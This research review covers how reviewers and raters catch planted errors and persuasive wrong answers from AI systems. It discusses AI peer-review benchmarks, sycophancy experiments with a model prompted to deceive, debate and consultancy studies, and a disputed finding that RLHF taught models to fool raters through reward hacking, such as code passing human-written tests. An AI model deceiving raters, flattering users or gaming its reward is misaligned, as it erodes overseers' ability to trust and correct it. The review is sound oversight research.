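Catch rates also depend on the kind of error. In all three papers, the BMJ's reviewers caught biased randomisation more often than any other major error. Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are particularly likely to miss errors about a study's context. Randomisation is a standard item to check in any trial, but a reviewer can judge the context only by knowing something about the study's circumstances.

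Inconsistencies within a paper can also be hard to spot. NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review*, a news summary for health professionals, cites a study in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a report of a clinical trial. The readers included students as well as doctors and scientists, so this is not a rate for experts. They found about two discrepancies each, similar to the two or three errors out of eight or nine that the BMJ's reviewers found, although their catch rate was much lower. People may report a handful of problems however many a text contains. If so, planting more errors would lower the catch rate.

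Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether AI systems that review scientific papers can find errors planted in them. Neither compares the systems with human reviewers on the same altered papers, but they show in some detail which kinds of error are hard to find.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested 11 AI systems on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. Litvak's first errors were too easy for the models, so he made them subtler, partly by deleting text as well as altering it. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning, caught 71 of the 100 errors. The weakest, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. All the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times found no more errors, but combining different models did, so the models missed partly different errors. Litvak mentions that a University of Chicago group got a similar best result,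 71.6%, with errors planted in papers from eight subject areas.

All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. For example, Litvak had removed from one paper the information about preregistration (a public record of a study's plan made before the results are known) and the statement that the researchers had disclosed all their measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without these assurances, a reader cannot tell whether the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the one that worked. Omissions are hard to find because every remaining sentence may be accurate, so a reviewer has to think of what should be there. The summary that left out Minecraft had the same kind of flaw. Litvak believes a careful reviewer would have asked about the missing disclosures, but he did not test this with people.

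Litvak did not measure false alarms either. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, and caught 71 errors. The same model without the extra reasoning made 704 comments and caught 66. Many of these comments may describe real faults in the original papers, but nobody checked. A human reviewer who wrote 50 comments on a paper would probably also catch more than a third of the planted errors, so Litvak's 71% and the BMJ's 30% don't show that the machines are twice as good. The errors and subjects were different too, and Litvak used a model to decide which comments matched a planted error, with only spot checks by hand.

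Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, graded errors by subtlety and also tested the AI reviewers on unaltered papers. They used AI models to insert 357 errors into copies of 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, with at most four per copy. A subtle numerical error might be a mismatch in the second decimal place between the abstract and the main text, while a blatant one might be percentages that add up to more than 100. A subtle citation error slightly misquotes a value from another paper, while a blatant one reverses that paper's conclusion.

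The three strongest systems caught between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors, while two small models with freely available weights caught fewer than 5% of even the blatant ones. The next table shows the percentage of errors the strongest systems caught, first in astrophysics and then in machine learning. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, combines several models with programs that check calculations, and it retrieves the papers a manuscript cites. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run programs and download papers.

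| Kind of error | Skepthical | GPT-5.5 | Claude Code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Misrepresented citations | 46.7 / 53.3 | 18.2 / 57.8 | 26.7 / 60.0 |
| Numbers | 80.0 / 91.1 | 79.5 / 91.1 | 91.1 / 86.7 |
| Mathematics | 73.8 / 77.8 | 75.6 / 91.1 | 71.4 / 71.1 |
| General problems | 82.2 / 84.4 | 72.7 / 84.4 | 55.6 / 75.6 |
| All errors | 70.6 / 76.7 | 61.3 / 81.1 | 61.0 / 73.3 |

Misrepresented citations were the hardest errors to catch overall, since the evidence against them is usually in another paper. In astrophysics, Skepthical did best because it always retrieved the cited papers. Claude Code had access to the same archive but never opened any of them. Skepthical's advantage disappeared in machine learning, and Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models' existing knowledge of that literature was enough for them to recognise many of the misrepresentations.

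Claude Code's results also show how much a catch rate can depend on instructions. It caught 28.8% of the astrophysics errors when the researchers asked for a referee report in one sentence. The same model with the same tools caught 61.0% when given detailed instructions. According to the logs, Claude Code responded to the short request by reading each paper and replying without running any calculations, but with the detailed instructions it wrote and ran 21 multi-line scripts across the copies of the 15 papers. Its lower score therefore came at least partly from skipping checks it was able to make. The BMJ's researchers had no comparable record of what each reviewer had checked.

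Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms on the unaltered papers as the share of each system's objections that were clearly wrong, rather than the share of clean items rejected. Excluding the two small models, this share was below 9% for every system in astrophysics, but 10% or more for some in machine learning, with a maximum of 22.7%. Mathematical objections were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of them were wrong in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. For most kinds of objection, other AI models judged which were wrong. Humans checked the grading only for the detection of planted errors in a single paper.

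## How are persuasive wrong answers made and mixed into a rating queue?

A persuasive wrong answer argues for a false conclusion throughout, whereas a planted error is confined to a sentence or line of code that a reviewer can point to. *Towards Understanding* (2023) gives an example in which a user says that the sun is yellow when viewed from space. A model instructed to deceive people agrees, and claims that the sun looks white in photographs only because NASA's cameras have special filters.

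That paper is an early version of *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). They use "sycophancy" to mean a model seeking human approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a mistaken user. To test whether people reward it, they needed wrong answers that were as convincing as possible and correct answers to compare them with.

### Building the answers

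Researchers start with questions that have settled answers. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions. About 75 came from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, about 50 from a podcast that debunks health fads, and the rest from GPT-4.

Raters may already know the truth about a common misconception, which helps them judge any answer about it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) removed this advantage by asking about science-fiction stories that their raters had not read. Both studies used questions that every earlier reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, and paired the right answer with the most tempting wrong one. Khan and colleagues found that models often concede when they have to argue for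 a wrong answer, but do so less often when that answer is plausible.

The next step is to write the best available case for the false answer. Sharma and colleagues told a version of Claude 1.3 to subtly fool people into believing incorrect statements. For each misconception, they sampled 4,096 paragraphs and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. This method, called best-of-N sampling, finds the answer that human raters would probably favour, and it doesn't require training a new model.

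Someone other than the raters then has to confirm that the answer is wrong. One of Sharma's team checked GPT-4's suggested misconceptions using web searches and GPT-4 itself, and the team concedes that some may be true. The team sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty by asking Claude 2 how likely each was to be true. True claims would tend to end up in the hardest level, so these mistakes are probably concentrated there. That level includes the claim that the Weight Watchers programme is sensible and long-standing, which is partly a matter of opinion.

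A few true claims mislabelled as false can noticeably raise the measured fooling rate. Suppose raters choose the deceptive answer for 30% of the claims that are false and 80% of those that are actually true. If a tenth of the claims are mislabelled, the measured rate is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 80% = 35%, five points too high.

Researchers also need to check the wrong answer, because a model may refute the claim it was asked to defend. In a related experiment, Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2 to check whether each answer clearly refuted the misconception.

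Correct and incorrect answers should also match in length and format, or raters may respond to the presentation. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo, as judge, favoured longer arguments even when they were worse, so they limited word counts. Sharma and colleagues had the same model write a paragraph for each side, but describe best-of-4,096 selection only for the deceptive one. If the truthful paragraph was an ordinary sample, the comparison is between the most polished falsehood and an average correction. Selecting both in the same way would better isolate the effect of the falsehood itself.

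Researchers then mix both kinds of answer into ordinary work and keep the resulting ratings out of the training data. The mix has to prevent raters from using a shortcut to find the right answer. In the sycophancy experiment, the user was always mistaken, so a rater who noticed this could avoid being fooled by always choosing the answer that disagreed with the user. Adding users who are right, along with persuasive answers that wrongly correct them, would make this shortcut fail.

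Finally, the researchers record either approval of a single answer or a preference between two. The resulting fooling rates are not interchangeable, because a rater who approves everything has a rate of 100%, while one who picks at random between a right and a wrong answer has a rate of 50%.

### What a whole argument tests

A planted error tests whether raters notice a flaw, while a persuasive wrong answer tests whether they accept a false conclusion. A rater can pass either test and fail the other. For example, someone who knows that the sun looks white from space can reject the NASA explanation without knowing whether the cameras have filters. Someone else may doubt the filters and still believe that the sun is yellow.

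The argument may also mislead by omission, as some planted errors do. Someone defending the wrong answer to a question about a story can quote the story accurately but leave out the passage that shows the answer is wrong.

Recchia and colleagues, who built the *FindTheFlaws* datasets, note that research on supervising AI has mostly checked whether judges reach the right verdict and seldom whether they have found the real problem. They worry that judges who are right for the wrong reasons may not stay right on harder problems. Researchers can get a better idea of whether raters found the real problem by asking them to explain their verdicts, but this also makes them more careful than usual.

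### How often people preferred the deceptive answer

Sharma and colleagues showed each pair of answers to five crowdworkers, which gave 1,330 comparisons. The workers saw the user's mistaken statement, the deceptive answer and a truthful answer that explained the mistake. They chose the answer they thought was better, without looking anything up.

People usually preferred the truthful answer, but less often as the misconceptions became harder. *Towards Understanding* reports that the average worker preferred the deceptive answer in over 35% of cases at the hardest level. The later version leaves out this figure and shows the human rates in a chart.

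The 35% applies to only one of eight difficulty levels, though it is not far from the 50% that guessing between two answers would produce. The difficulty scale is also uneven. Claude 2 gave 76% of the misconceptions less than a 1% chance of being true. If the levels are about equal in size, the six easiest consist almost entirely of these claims, and nearly all the claims it gave a higher chance are in the two hardest.

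The workers were also rating answers to someone else's mistaken belief. Sharma and colleagues expect this to make the ratings more reliable, since an outsider has no belief to defend. A user who rates answers in their own conversation may be easier to fool.

*Towards Understanding* reports that combining several people's preferences improved the results. If five raters each independently preferred the deceptive answer 35% of the time, a majority would prefer it about 24% of the time. The real improvement would be smaller if the same paragraphs fooled most of the raters, which is likely when researchers have selected the text to persuade.

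How often raters prefer a deceptive answer also depends on the truthful answer it is paired with, so readers of a preference study need to know how good the correct answers were. For example, at the hardest level, the reward model used to train Claude 2 rated the deceptive paragraph higher than the truthful explanation 45% of the time. When the truthful answer was only a short denial, such as "I don't think that's right", it rated the deceptive paragraph higher for 95% of all the misconceptions.

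### An assertive tone

The deceptive paragraphs differed from ordinary answers in several ways, so the experiment does not show what made them persuasive. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) isolated one possible cause in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* by varying how assertive the answers were.

Researchers asked five language models to summarise news articles, describe products and write how-to guides. In a hidden instruction, they told the model to answer either authoritatively and persuasively, as if it knew the subject well, or cautiously, as if it did not. They used other instructions to vary the complexity of the language. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of the answers, another marked errors and a third rated assertiveness and complexity.

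Changing an answer's tone can also change how many errors it contains, so the three researchers checked a sample of 300 answers for each type of error themselves and treated their labels as an estimate of the truth. Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors overall than the researchers did, and they missed more in assertive answers than in cautious ones.

Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without a special instruction, while the researchers found fewer. Hosking and colleagues noticed that cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The cautious tone apparently led crowdworkers to underestimate how accurate these answers were.

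The researchers' own labels are a weak point. They knew what they were testing for, and they acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. They also compared overall error rates rather than verdicts on individual wrong answers, so the experiment shows that tone shifts judgement but not how often raters are fooled. A cleaner test would use the same false claims written in both tones and randomly assign each rater to one version.

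An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests how tone could have this effect. The researchers mixed in answers that a model had written for a different request. These answers were irrelevant but no less accurate, and the instructions told workers to judge factual accuracy on its own. The workers still marked more factual errors and internal contradictions in them. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a general impression first and let it influence how they judge particular errors. If so, raters may find fewer errors in a confident answer because it makes a good first impression.

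### An adviser who is wrong half the time

In a design called consultancy, the judge can ask questions, unlike crowdworkers who compare two paragraphs. Researchers give an adviser, the consultant, one of two possible answers to defend, and that answer is wrong half the time. The judge questions the consultant without knowing whether the answer is right, then decides. Sessions with a wrong answer produce the persuasive wrong answers, and sessions with a right answer serve as the clean items.

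Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people at New York University, including 12 undergraduates from its debate team, to act as consultants and judges. The consultant had read the story and could support an argument with short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge saw only what the consultant wrote and could continue for as many rounds as they liked, though continuing slightly lowered their score. The researchers also ran sessions with GPT-4 as the consultant.

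| Consultant | Judge correct when consultant was honest | Judge correct when consultant was dishonest | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human | about 88% | 60% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 87% | 80% |

The paper states that dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time. The 88% is calculated from that rate and the overall accuracy, assuming half the sessions were honest. The 40% is based on about 48 of the 96 sessions with human consultants, so its standard error is around 7 percentage points.

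GPT-4 fooled judges only 13% of the time when it was dishonest, but judges also disbelieved it 26% of the time when it was honest. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges often caught it in a clumsy lie or got it to argue for the other side, which gave them a clear reason to reject its answer. When it was honest, nothing settled the question as clearly, and some doubt remained. Repeats also made up 26% of the material GPT-4 quoted.

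The overall accuracy conceals these differences. If *h* is the share of honest consultants whom the judge believes and *f* is the fooling rate, then

accuracy = ½*h* + ½(1 − *f*) = ½ + (*h* − *f*)/2

Accuracy depends only on the gap between *h* and *f*. A judge who believes everyone and a judge who believes no one both score 50%, although the first judge's fooling rate is 100% and the second's is zero.

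The formula also puts bounds on the fooling rate in Khan and colleagues' consultancy results, which show the split between right and wrong consultants in a chart. Human judges were 78% accurate overall and less accurate when the consultant was wrong, so the fooling rate must be above 22%. It can't exceed 44%, because even a judge who believed every honest consultant would need to reject 56% of the dishonest ones to reach 78%. This range includes the 40% that Michael and colleagues found with human consultants.

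Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo models as consultants and chose the most persuasive of 16 versions of their arguments. That may be why these consultants fooled people more often than the GPT-4 consultants in the earlier study, though the judges and the rules of the exchange also differed. AI judges were much less accurate than people, at 54%. By the same formula, they believed honest consultants only about 8 percentage points more often than dishonest ones.

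Judges seem to have been misled more by missing evidence than by rhetoric. Michael and colleagues examined the sessions with human consultants in which the judge chose wrongly. In 52% of them, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, while style or emotional appeal played a part in only 8%, or about two sessions. The categories overlap, and it is hard to be sure afterwards why someone was persuaded. But the result fits an experiment by Khan and colleagues, in which an AI judge was less accurate when consultants could only argue than when they could also give verified quotations. Without such quotations, a consultant arguing for the wrong answer can invent a version of the story that the judge has no way to check.

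A rival who supplies the missing evidence might therefore help. Michael and colleagues tested this by adding a second expert who argued for the other answer, and judges' accuracy rose to 84%. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes an intermediate version called double consultancy, in which the judge reads arguments for both answers but neither consultant sees the other's. Comparing it with a full debate shows how much the judge gains from seeing the two sides respond to each other.

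### An adviser who is usually right

Judges in these experiments knew that the consultant might well be lying, but someone rating a modern AI system has good reason to expect a correct answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue in *Confirmation bias* that this expectation itself leads to errors, because people favour information that fits what they already believe and tend to assume that a machine's answer is right.

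They therefore used open consultancy, in which the model gives the answer it would normally give. In their first study, 192 people discussed difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that answered 75% of them correctly. The participants knew only that it was right most of the time. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

Reading both arguments did not improve accuracy overall, but it did help when the model was wrong. This improvement matters most for measuring how often raters are fooled, and it would not show up in overall accuracy alone.

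Always trusting the model also becomes a much better strategy under open consultancy. It gives an accuracy of 50% when the adviser is wrong half the time and 75% in this study, where the adviser is wrong a quarter of the time, although the fooling rate is 100% in both cases. A judge who behaved as in the sessions with human consultants, believing 88% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, would score 81% (0.75 × 88% + 0.25 × 60%), only six points better than someone who always trusted the model. As models improve, overall accuracy will be a weaker measure of whether people can recognise a wrong answer.

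In the second study, people read long answers by GPT-4 and then researched the questions online, some with the model's guidance on how to check its claims. With or without this guidance, they became more confident in the model's answers, even when the answers were wrong. This result suggests that people can use a search to confirm what they have just read, so letting raters look things up may not protect them from persuasive falsehoods.

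Raters' existing beliefs also matter. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after hearing from a consultant who was wrong half the time. When the consultant argued for what people already believed, their accuracy barely changed, from 60.0% to 61.3%. Among people with mainstream views, it fell slightly, from 61.3% to 59.5%. Hearing from the consultant also tended to make people more confident, whether or not they were right. Raters can accept a wrong answer without being persuaded if they already believe it, so researchers who want to know whether the argument fooled them should ask for their opinions beforehand.

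### Is prompted deception a worst case?

Developers do not normally instruct their models to fool people. The deceptive paragraphs in the sycophancy study came from such an instruction and were then selected from 4,096 attempts, so they may be far more misleading than the mistakes a model makes while trying to help. Michael and colleagues also describe consultancy as a worst-case variant of RLHF. So neither the 35% nor the 40% figure estimates how often raters approve ordinary wrong answers, or how many of all ratings are mistaken.

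The experiments don't establish an upper limit on how often people can be fooled, although "worst case" can suggest one. A model told to deceive may still be bad at it. GPT-4 argued so badly for wrong answers that judges were more accurate when it was dishonest. Michael and colleagues attribute this partly to training that had rewarded helpfulness and honesty, and they hadn't tried hard to find the best prompt. The consultants in both studies were models from 2023 or early 2024, and more capable ones may fool people more often.

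Training could also push answers towards this case without anyone asking for deception. Choosing the best of many samples with a reward model is a simple version of the pressure that RLHF applies. Khan and colleagues tested its effect with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. As they selected more strongly for persuasive arguments, consultants with wrong answers improved more than those with right ones, and the judge's accuracy fell. The researchers suggest that the models already defended correct answers well, so they had more room to improve when defending wrong ones. In the 2024 study of self-play, the researchers went further and trained the consultants to maximise their score with the judge.

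These consultants could not choose which answer to defend. A model in ordinary training can also gain approval by switching to the correct answer, so the pressure to win approval may make it more truthful. Sharma and colleagues found signs that this pressure can favor both truthful and deceptive answers. They used the reward model for Claude 2 to select from the deceptive model's 4,096 paragraphs for each misconception. The selected answers were more truthful overall than unselected ones, but at the hardest level about 75% of them still failed to refute the misconception. A judge that always picked a truthful answer when one was available would have failed in about 25% of cases. So for roughly half of the hardest misconceptions, the reward model selected a deceptive answer even though a truthful one was available.

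Training Claude 2 with RLHF gave similarly mixed results. Its feedback on arguments came to depend more on whether the user liked them, and it more often repeated a user's mistake about who had written a poem. But its tendency to change factual answers to suit the user did not increase substantially. Some sycophancy was already present before RLHF began, so RLHF can't be the only cause.

Ordinary preference data also suggest a weaker pressure than the deceptive paragraphs do. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from data Anthropic had collected to make its models more helpful. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, but no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers. GPT-4 judged which answers were truthful, so any mistakes it made affect that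 last result.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examines whether human preferences encourage sycophancy, using three preference datasets and a grading method that accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the effect varied between datasets. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreeing was appropriate. The pressure towards sycophancy therefore seems to depend on the subject and on how people were asked to rate.

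Hosking and colleagues found what they call preliminary evidence that training on human preferences makes models more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality, but the models also differed in many other ways.

The reply to the objection is therefore plausible but only partly tested. To test it directly, researchers would train a model on human approval, let it choose its own answers, and count how many of the approved answers are wrong. They would need tasks whose answers they can check.

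## What do tasks with checkable answers show about fooling?

In the checkable-task design, raters judge a model's own attempts at problems whose answers researchers can check, so there is no need to ask whether planted errors resemble real ones. However, researchers can't choose how subtle the mistakes are. A key that holds only the right answer also doesn't show where the model went wrong, so such a study can measure a fooling rate but usually not a catch rate.

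Wen and colleagues used checkable tasks to test whether RLHF makes a model's wrong answers more convincing. Half the study used programming exercises from APPS, and the other half used questions about long reading passages.

### Three minutes for a passage, ten for a program

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Three to five people had answered each question without a time limit, and their answers were combined to make the answer key. Each question had four options, but Wen's team kept only the right one and the most popular wrong one. The model chose between them and wrote an argument for its choice.

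The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, saw the passage, the question, both options and the model's argument. They had three minutes to decide which option was right. A 5,000-token passage is roughly 3,700 words and takes about fifteen minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so the raters could only search for the relevant part. The researchers had hired 45 people and dropped those who did badly in training, particularly anyone who blindly agreed with the model, so the remaining raters were probably harder to fool than an ordinary sample.

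The ten programming raters followed the same procedure as in the opening case, with ten minutes per program. A program counted as right only if it passed every APPS test for its exercise.

Raters earned more for accurate verdicts. On the reading task, they received $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Programmers also stated their confidence, as this table shows.

| Programmer's verdict | Pay if correct | Pay if wrong |
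|---|---:|---:|
| Given with 100% confidence | $9 | $1 |
| Given with 75% confidence | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

A programmer who thinks a verdict has probability *p* of being correct can expect to earn 1 + 8*p* dollars by claiming full confidence and 2 + 2*p* dollars by claiming 75%. Full confidence pays more whenever *p* is above 1/6, and nobody gives a verdict they consider less than 50% likely. So a programmer who cared only about average earnings would always claim full confidence, which supports the researchers' warning about the confidence figures.

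The researchers started with two small models, Meta's Llama-2-7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming. They trained each to imitate existing answers, which produced the versions before RLHF. They then trained the reading model separately, once with each of two reward models. One reward model imitated judgements of arguments that Khan and colleagues had collected for their study of persuasive models. The other imitated preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. The researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each exercise.

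### More approvals of wrong answers after training

The raters judged answers to 250 questions per dataset and did not know which version of the model had written them. The fooling rates in the table cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, while the other columns cover all answers. "Approval" is the share of answers that raters accepted, and "errors" is the share of verdicts in which raters either accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one.

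| Task and source of reward | Fooling rate before → after | Errors before → after | Rise in approval (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 |

Training barely improved the models' correctness in any of the three cases. A developer who looked only at approval would have concluded that all three models had improved.

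The increase in fooling is unlikely to be chance, although the programming result is less certain. Wen and colleagues chose 200 of the 250 questions so that both versions were right on 100 and wrong on the other 100, so each fooling rate covers about 100 questions. If each answer received one verdict, the standard error is about 5 percentage points for each rate and about 7 for the difference between two rates. They also compared each rater's errors on the two versions. Between 71% and 76% of the reading raters and nine of the ten programmers made more errors on the post-RLHF version. The *p*-value was 0.003 for both reading comparisons but 0.049 for programming.

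The other columns suggest that RLHF led raters to accept many more wrong answers but about as many right ones, or fewer, rather than making everything the model wrote look better. If correctness stays the same, approving more wrong answers raises the error rate, while approving more right ones lowers it. The change in right approvals, as a share of all answers, is then half the difference between the rise in approval and the rise in errors. For the reading model trained on judgements of arguments, this is (6.0 − 15.6)/2, a fall of 4.8 percentage points. For the one trained on Chatbot Arena it is a rise of 1.0, and for programming it is close to zero.

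### Why both models had to be wrong

Comparing all of a model's wrong answers before and after training can be misleading, because training may remove some kinds of mistake and leave others. Suppose a model gets 100 questions wrong, with 50 obvious mistakes and 50 subtle ones. Raters approve 10% of the obvious mistakes and 60% of the subtle ones, so the fooling rate is 35%. Training then corrects 40 of the obvious mistakes and changes nothing else. Raters now approve 31 of the 60 remaining wrong answers, or 52%, although no answer has become more convincing.

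Restricting the comparison to questions that both versions got wrong prevents this. On the reading task, where only two options remained, both versions must have chosen the same wrong option. The comparison is therefore between different arguments for the same false answer, which isolates the effect of the argument. The programming comparison isolates it less well, because two programs can fail the same exercise in different ways.

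The restriction leaves out every question that only one version got wrong, so 65.1% is not the share of all the trained model's wrong answers that would fool these raters. The starting rate also depends on which questions remain, which is probably why the same reading model has a rate of 41.0% in one comparison and 46.7% in the other.

Before RLHF, raters on the reading task were fooled slightly less often than the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Afterwards they were fooled much more often than that, which suggests that the arguments misled them. The comparison with guessing is rough, though. The wrong option was the one earlier readers had found most tempting, and people in a hurry might prefer it without reading any argument. Counting "unsure" as rejection also lowers the fooling rates. For the programming task, 50% is a poor benchmark because raters who know that most programs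 fail difficult exercises have good reason to reject one they don't understand.

### How the wrong answers convinced people

Wen and colleagues read the raters' explanations to find out what had changed. The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but the evidence it invented before RLHF was often nonsensical or irrelevant, and raters noticed. The trained versions also chose real quotations more effectively. One question was whether a story's Belphins were robots or an alien race. Both the earlier version and a trained version wrongly answered aliens and quoted the story in support. A rater complained that the earlier version's quotation did not show that the Belphins weren't robots, but accepted the trained version's argument because it "provides the evidence needed".

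Before training, the model's arguments also contradicted their own conclusions, which made the errors easier to spot. In one, the model explained in detail why option A was right and then argued for B. After training, it defended B throughout. A rater with three minutes can spot a contradiction within a paragraph without consulting the passage, so a consistent argument removes one of the rater's few quick checks.

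Something similar happened with the programs. The raters often began by looking for code that would fail on unusual inputs. One exercise asked whether a cinema clerk could give change to everyone in a queue. The earlier program looked at the two previous customers even when there were none, and a rater immediately saw the mistake. The trained model's program checked that those customers existed. It was also wrong, but passed all five of the rater's tests.

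The trained model's faulty programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job) and more branches and loops. Raters who could not follow the code had to rely on tests, which were much easier than the official ones. A program that passes 26.8% of the official tests, like the one in the opening case, would pass four official tests drawn at random only about 0.5% of the time (0.268⁴).

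The model's reward and the raters' verdicts both depended on simple tests, so a program that handled simple inputs but failed on difficult ones would do well on both. This overlap is enough to explain how the model could pass the raters' tests without any information about the raters, although Wen and colleagues describe the result as the model learning to exploit tests that people write.

Their follow-up experiment supports the idea that the reward was responsible. They trained models with the answer key as the reward and showed people the answers to 160 of the original questions. Correctness improved, and the fooling rate rose much less than with the flawed rewards. On the reading task, the reward did not favor better explanations, and raters answered "unsure" more often. So training against a fixed reward does not by itself make wrong answers much more persuasive. The experiment does not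 show whether the flawed rewards had the same kind of flaws as those developers normally use.

### A model that could not see the story

The critique in ICLR Blogposts, by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, focuses on that question. They inspected the study's code while reusing it for their own work and found that training had cut each reading passage to about 480 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened passages, and it judged that the shortened one did not have enough information to determine the answer for 86–88% of the questions.

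The reward model had even less information, since it received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the story. It could learn which arguments sounded right but couldn't check whether they were. When a model usually can't find the answer and the judge that rewards it can't check, training rewards sounding convincing much more than being truthful.

The critics also noticed that the trained models in their own runs each chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The released pre-RLHF model chose B for 88.5% of questions. If the models that the raters judged did the same, many of the wrong answers had little to do with misreading the document. The model would have settled on a letter and then argued for it, much as a consultant in the debate experiments argues for an assigned answer. Nobody planted these errors, but they may be closer to assigned wrong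 answers than to the mistakes a capable model makes after reading a document.

Next, the critics repaired the setup for the Chatbot Arena reward. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, and gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. They also asked the model to reason before answering and changed the reward model's instructions. In the original setup, they had reproduced reward hacking, where the training reward rises while performance on the real task gets worse. After the repairs, the reward and task performance rose together, and the model's accuracy went from 49% to 72%.

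It is less clear which repair stopped the reward hacking. When the critics went back to the shortened passages but kept the new model and instructions, accuracy stayed close to guessing, yet the reward hacking did not return. They write that the original reward hacking was "entirely due" to the missing text, but their own result contradicts this. The missing text clearly kept the model from learning to answer correctly. The newer model or the new instructions were enough to stop the reward hacking, but the critics did not test the two separately. Each run needed eight specialised processors for about three days, and their budget was tight.

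They did not fix the other reading experiment, though its reward model also lacked the story. They did not retrain the programming model either, and they say they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts to its text explained most of the effect there.

### The reply, and what remains of the result

Wen's team answered that they had designed the flaws in the reward to imitate imperfect supervision. They had not told the model to deceive people, given it deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception, so they still consider the result unintended. They compared the missing story to a real rater's lack of time to check a long article, and pointed out that judges in the earlier debate studies had not seen the story either. They also said that training software commonly cuts long texts, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may have to do so.

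The comparison with a hurried rater partly justifies the reward model's limits. But the critics point out that judges in the debate studies had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. The people in this study could also read and search the passage, so the reward model had less information than the raters it stood in for. Nor does the comparison explain why the model being trained should be unable to read the story. A developer may well have raters who cannot check an answer, but would normally try to give the model enough information to answer correctly. The paper did not mention the restriction on either model, so its readers could not judge how ordinary the training was.

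Raters still approved 65.1%, 70.2% and 47.9% of the wrong answers they saw in the three trained conditions. The critics did not repeat the human experiment, and a flaw in how a model learned to write an argument does not change whether a person accepted it. These rates are good evidence that people with some relevant skill, a financial incentive and a few minutes can approve about half or more of a set of wrong answers.

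The claim that ordinary RLHF causes this is much weaker than it appeared in the paper, especially for reading. But the repaired run does not show that ordinary RLHF is harmless, because its model still answered 28% of questions wrongly and no person judged those answers. A model's remaining mistakes can become more convincing even as its accuracy rises, and measuring accuracy alone would not reveal this. Researchers could test this directly by showing people the wrong answers from the repaired run alongside wrong answers to the same questions from before training.

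Other researchers still build on the original claim. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) treats it as the closest earlier result and relies on the original study's finding that a detector of deliberate deception failed on these unplanned errors. The paper applies the same idea to references, another checkable task. Raters have to look up a reference to tell whether an answer is really sourced or only looks that way, and the usual ways of collecting preferences skip that time-consuming step.

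### Newer experiments with people

More recent studies have examined how people judge right and wrong AI answers, but none of those described here repeats the comparison before and after RLHF.

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people answered questions after seeing an answer from an AI system called Theta. They were right 67.2% of the time when Theta was right and 24.6% of the time when it was wrong. They also spent less time on the questions Theta got wrong (63 seconds versus 71), asked fewer follow-up questions and were slightly more confident.

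Theta's wrong answers may have fooled fewer than the roughly 75% of people who answered incorrectly, because some may have made a different mistake or would have given the same wrong answer without Theta. The researchers suggest that Theta's wrong answers may have matched people's intuitions. A group that answered without help would separate the mistakes people already make from those the AI causes, but neither this study nor Wen and colleagues' had one. Wen and colleagues compared two arguments for the same wrong option, which shows how much the argument's wording mattered but not how many people would have chosen that option anyway.

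*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) uses a design that can show whether a model's justification makes people approve wrong answers more often. Nineteen undergraduates who had passed a placement test judged answers to 40 mathematics problems at the level of American school competitions. Each student saw eight answers alone and eight with the model's justification, and never saw the same item in both forms. However, the researchers mainly wanted to find out which AI raters best imitate people, and they collected only 152 human ratings of each form. If half of those were of wrong answers, the difference between the two fooling rates would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the study could detect only a large effect.

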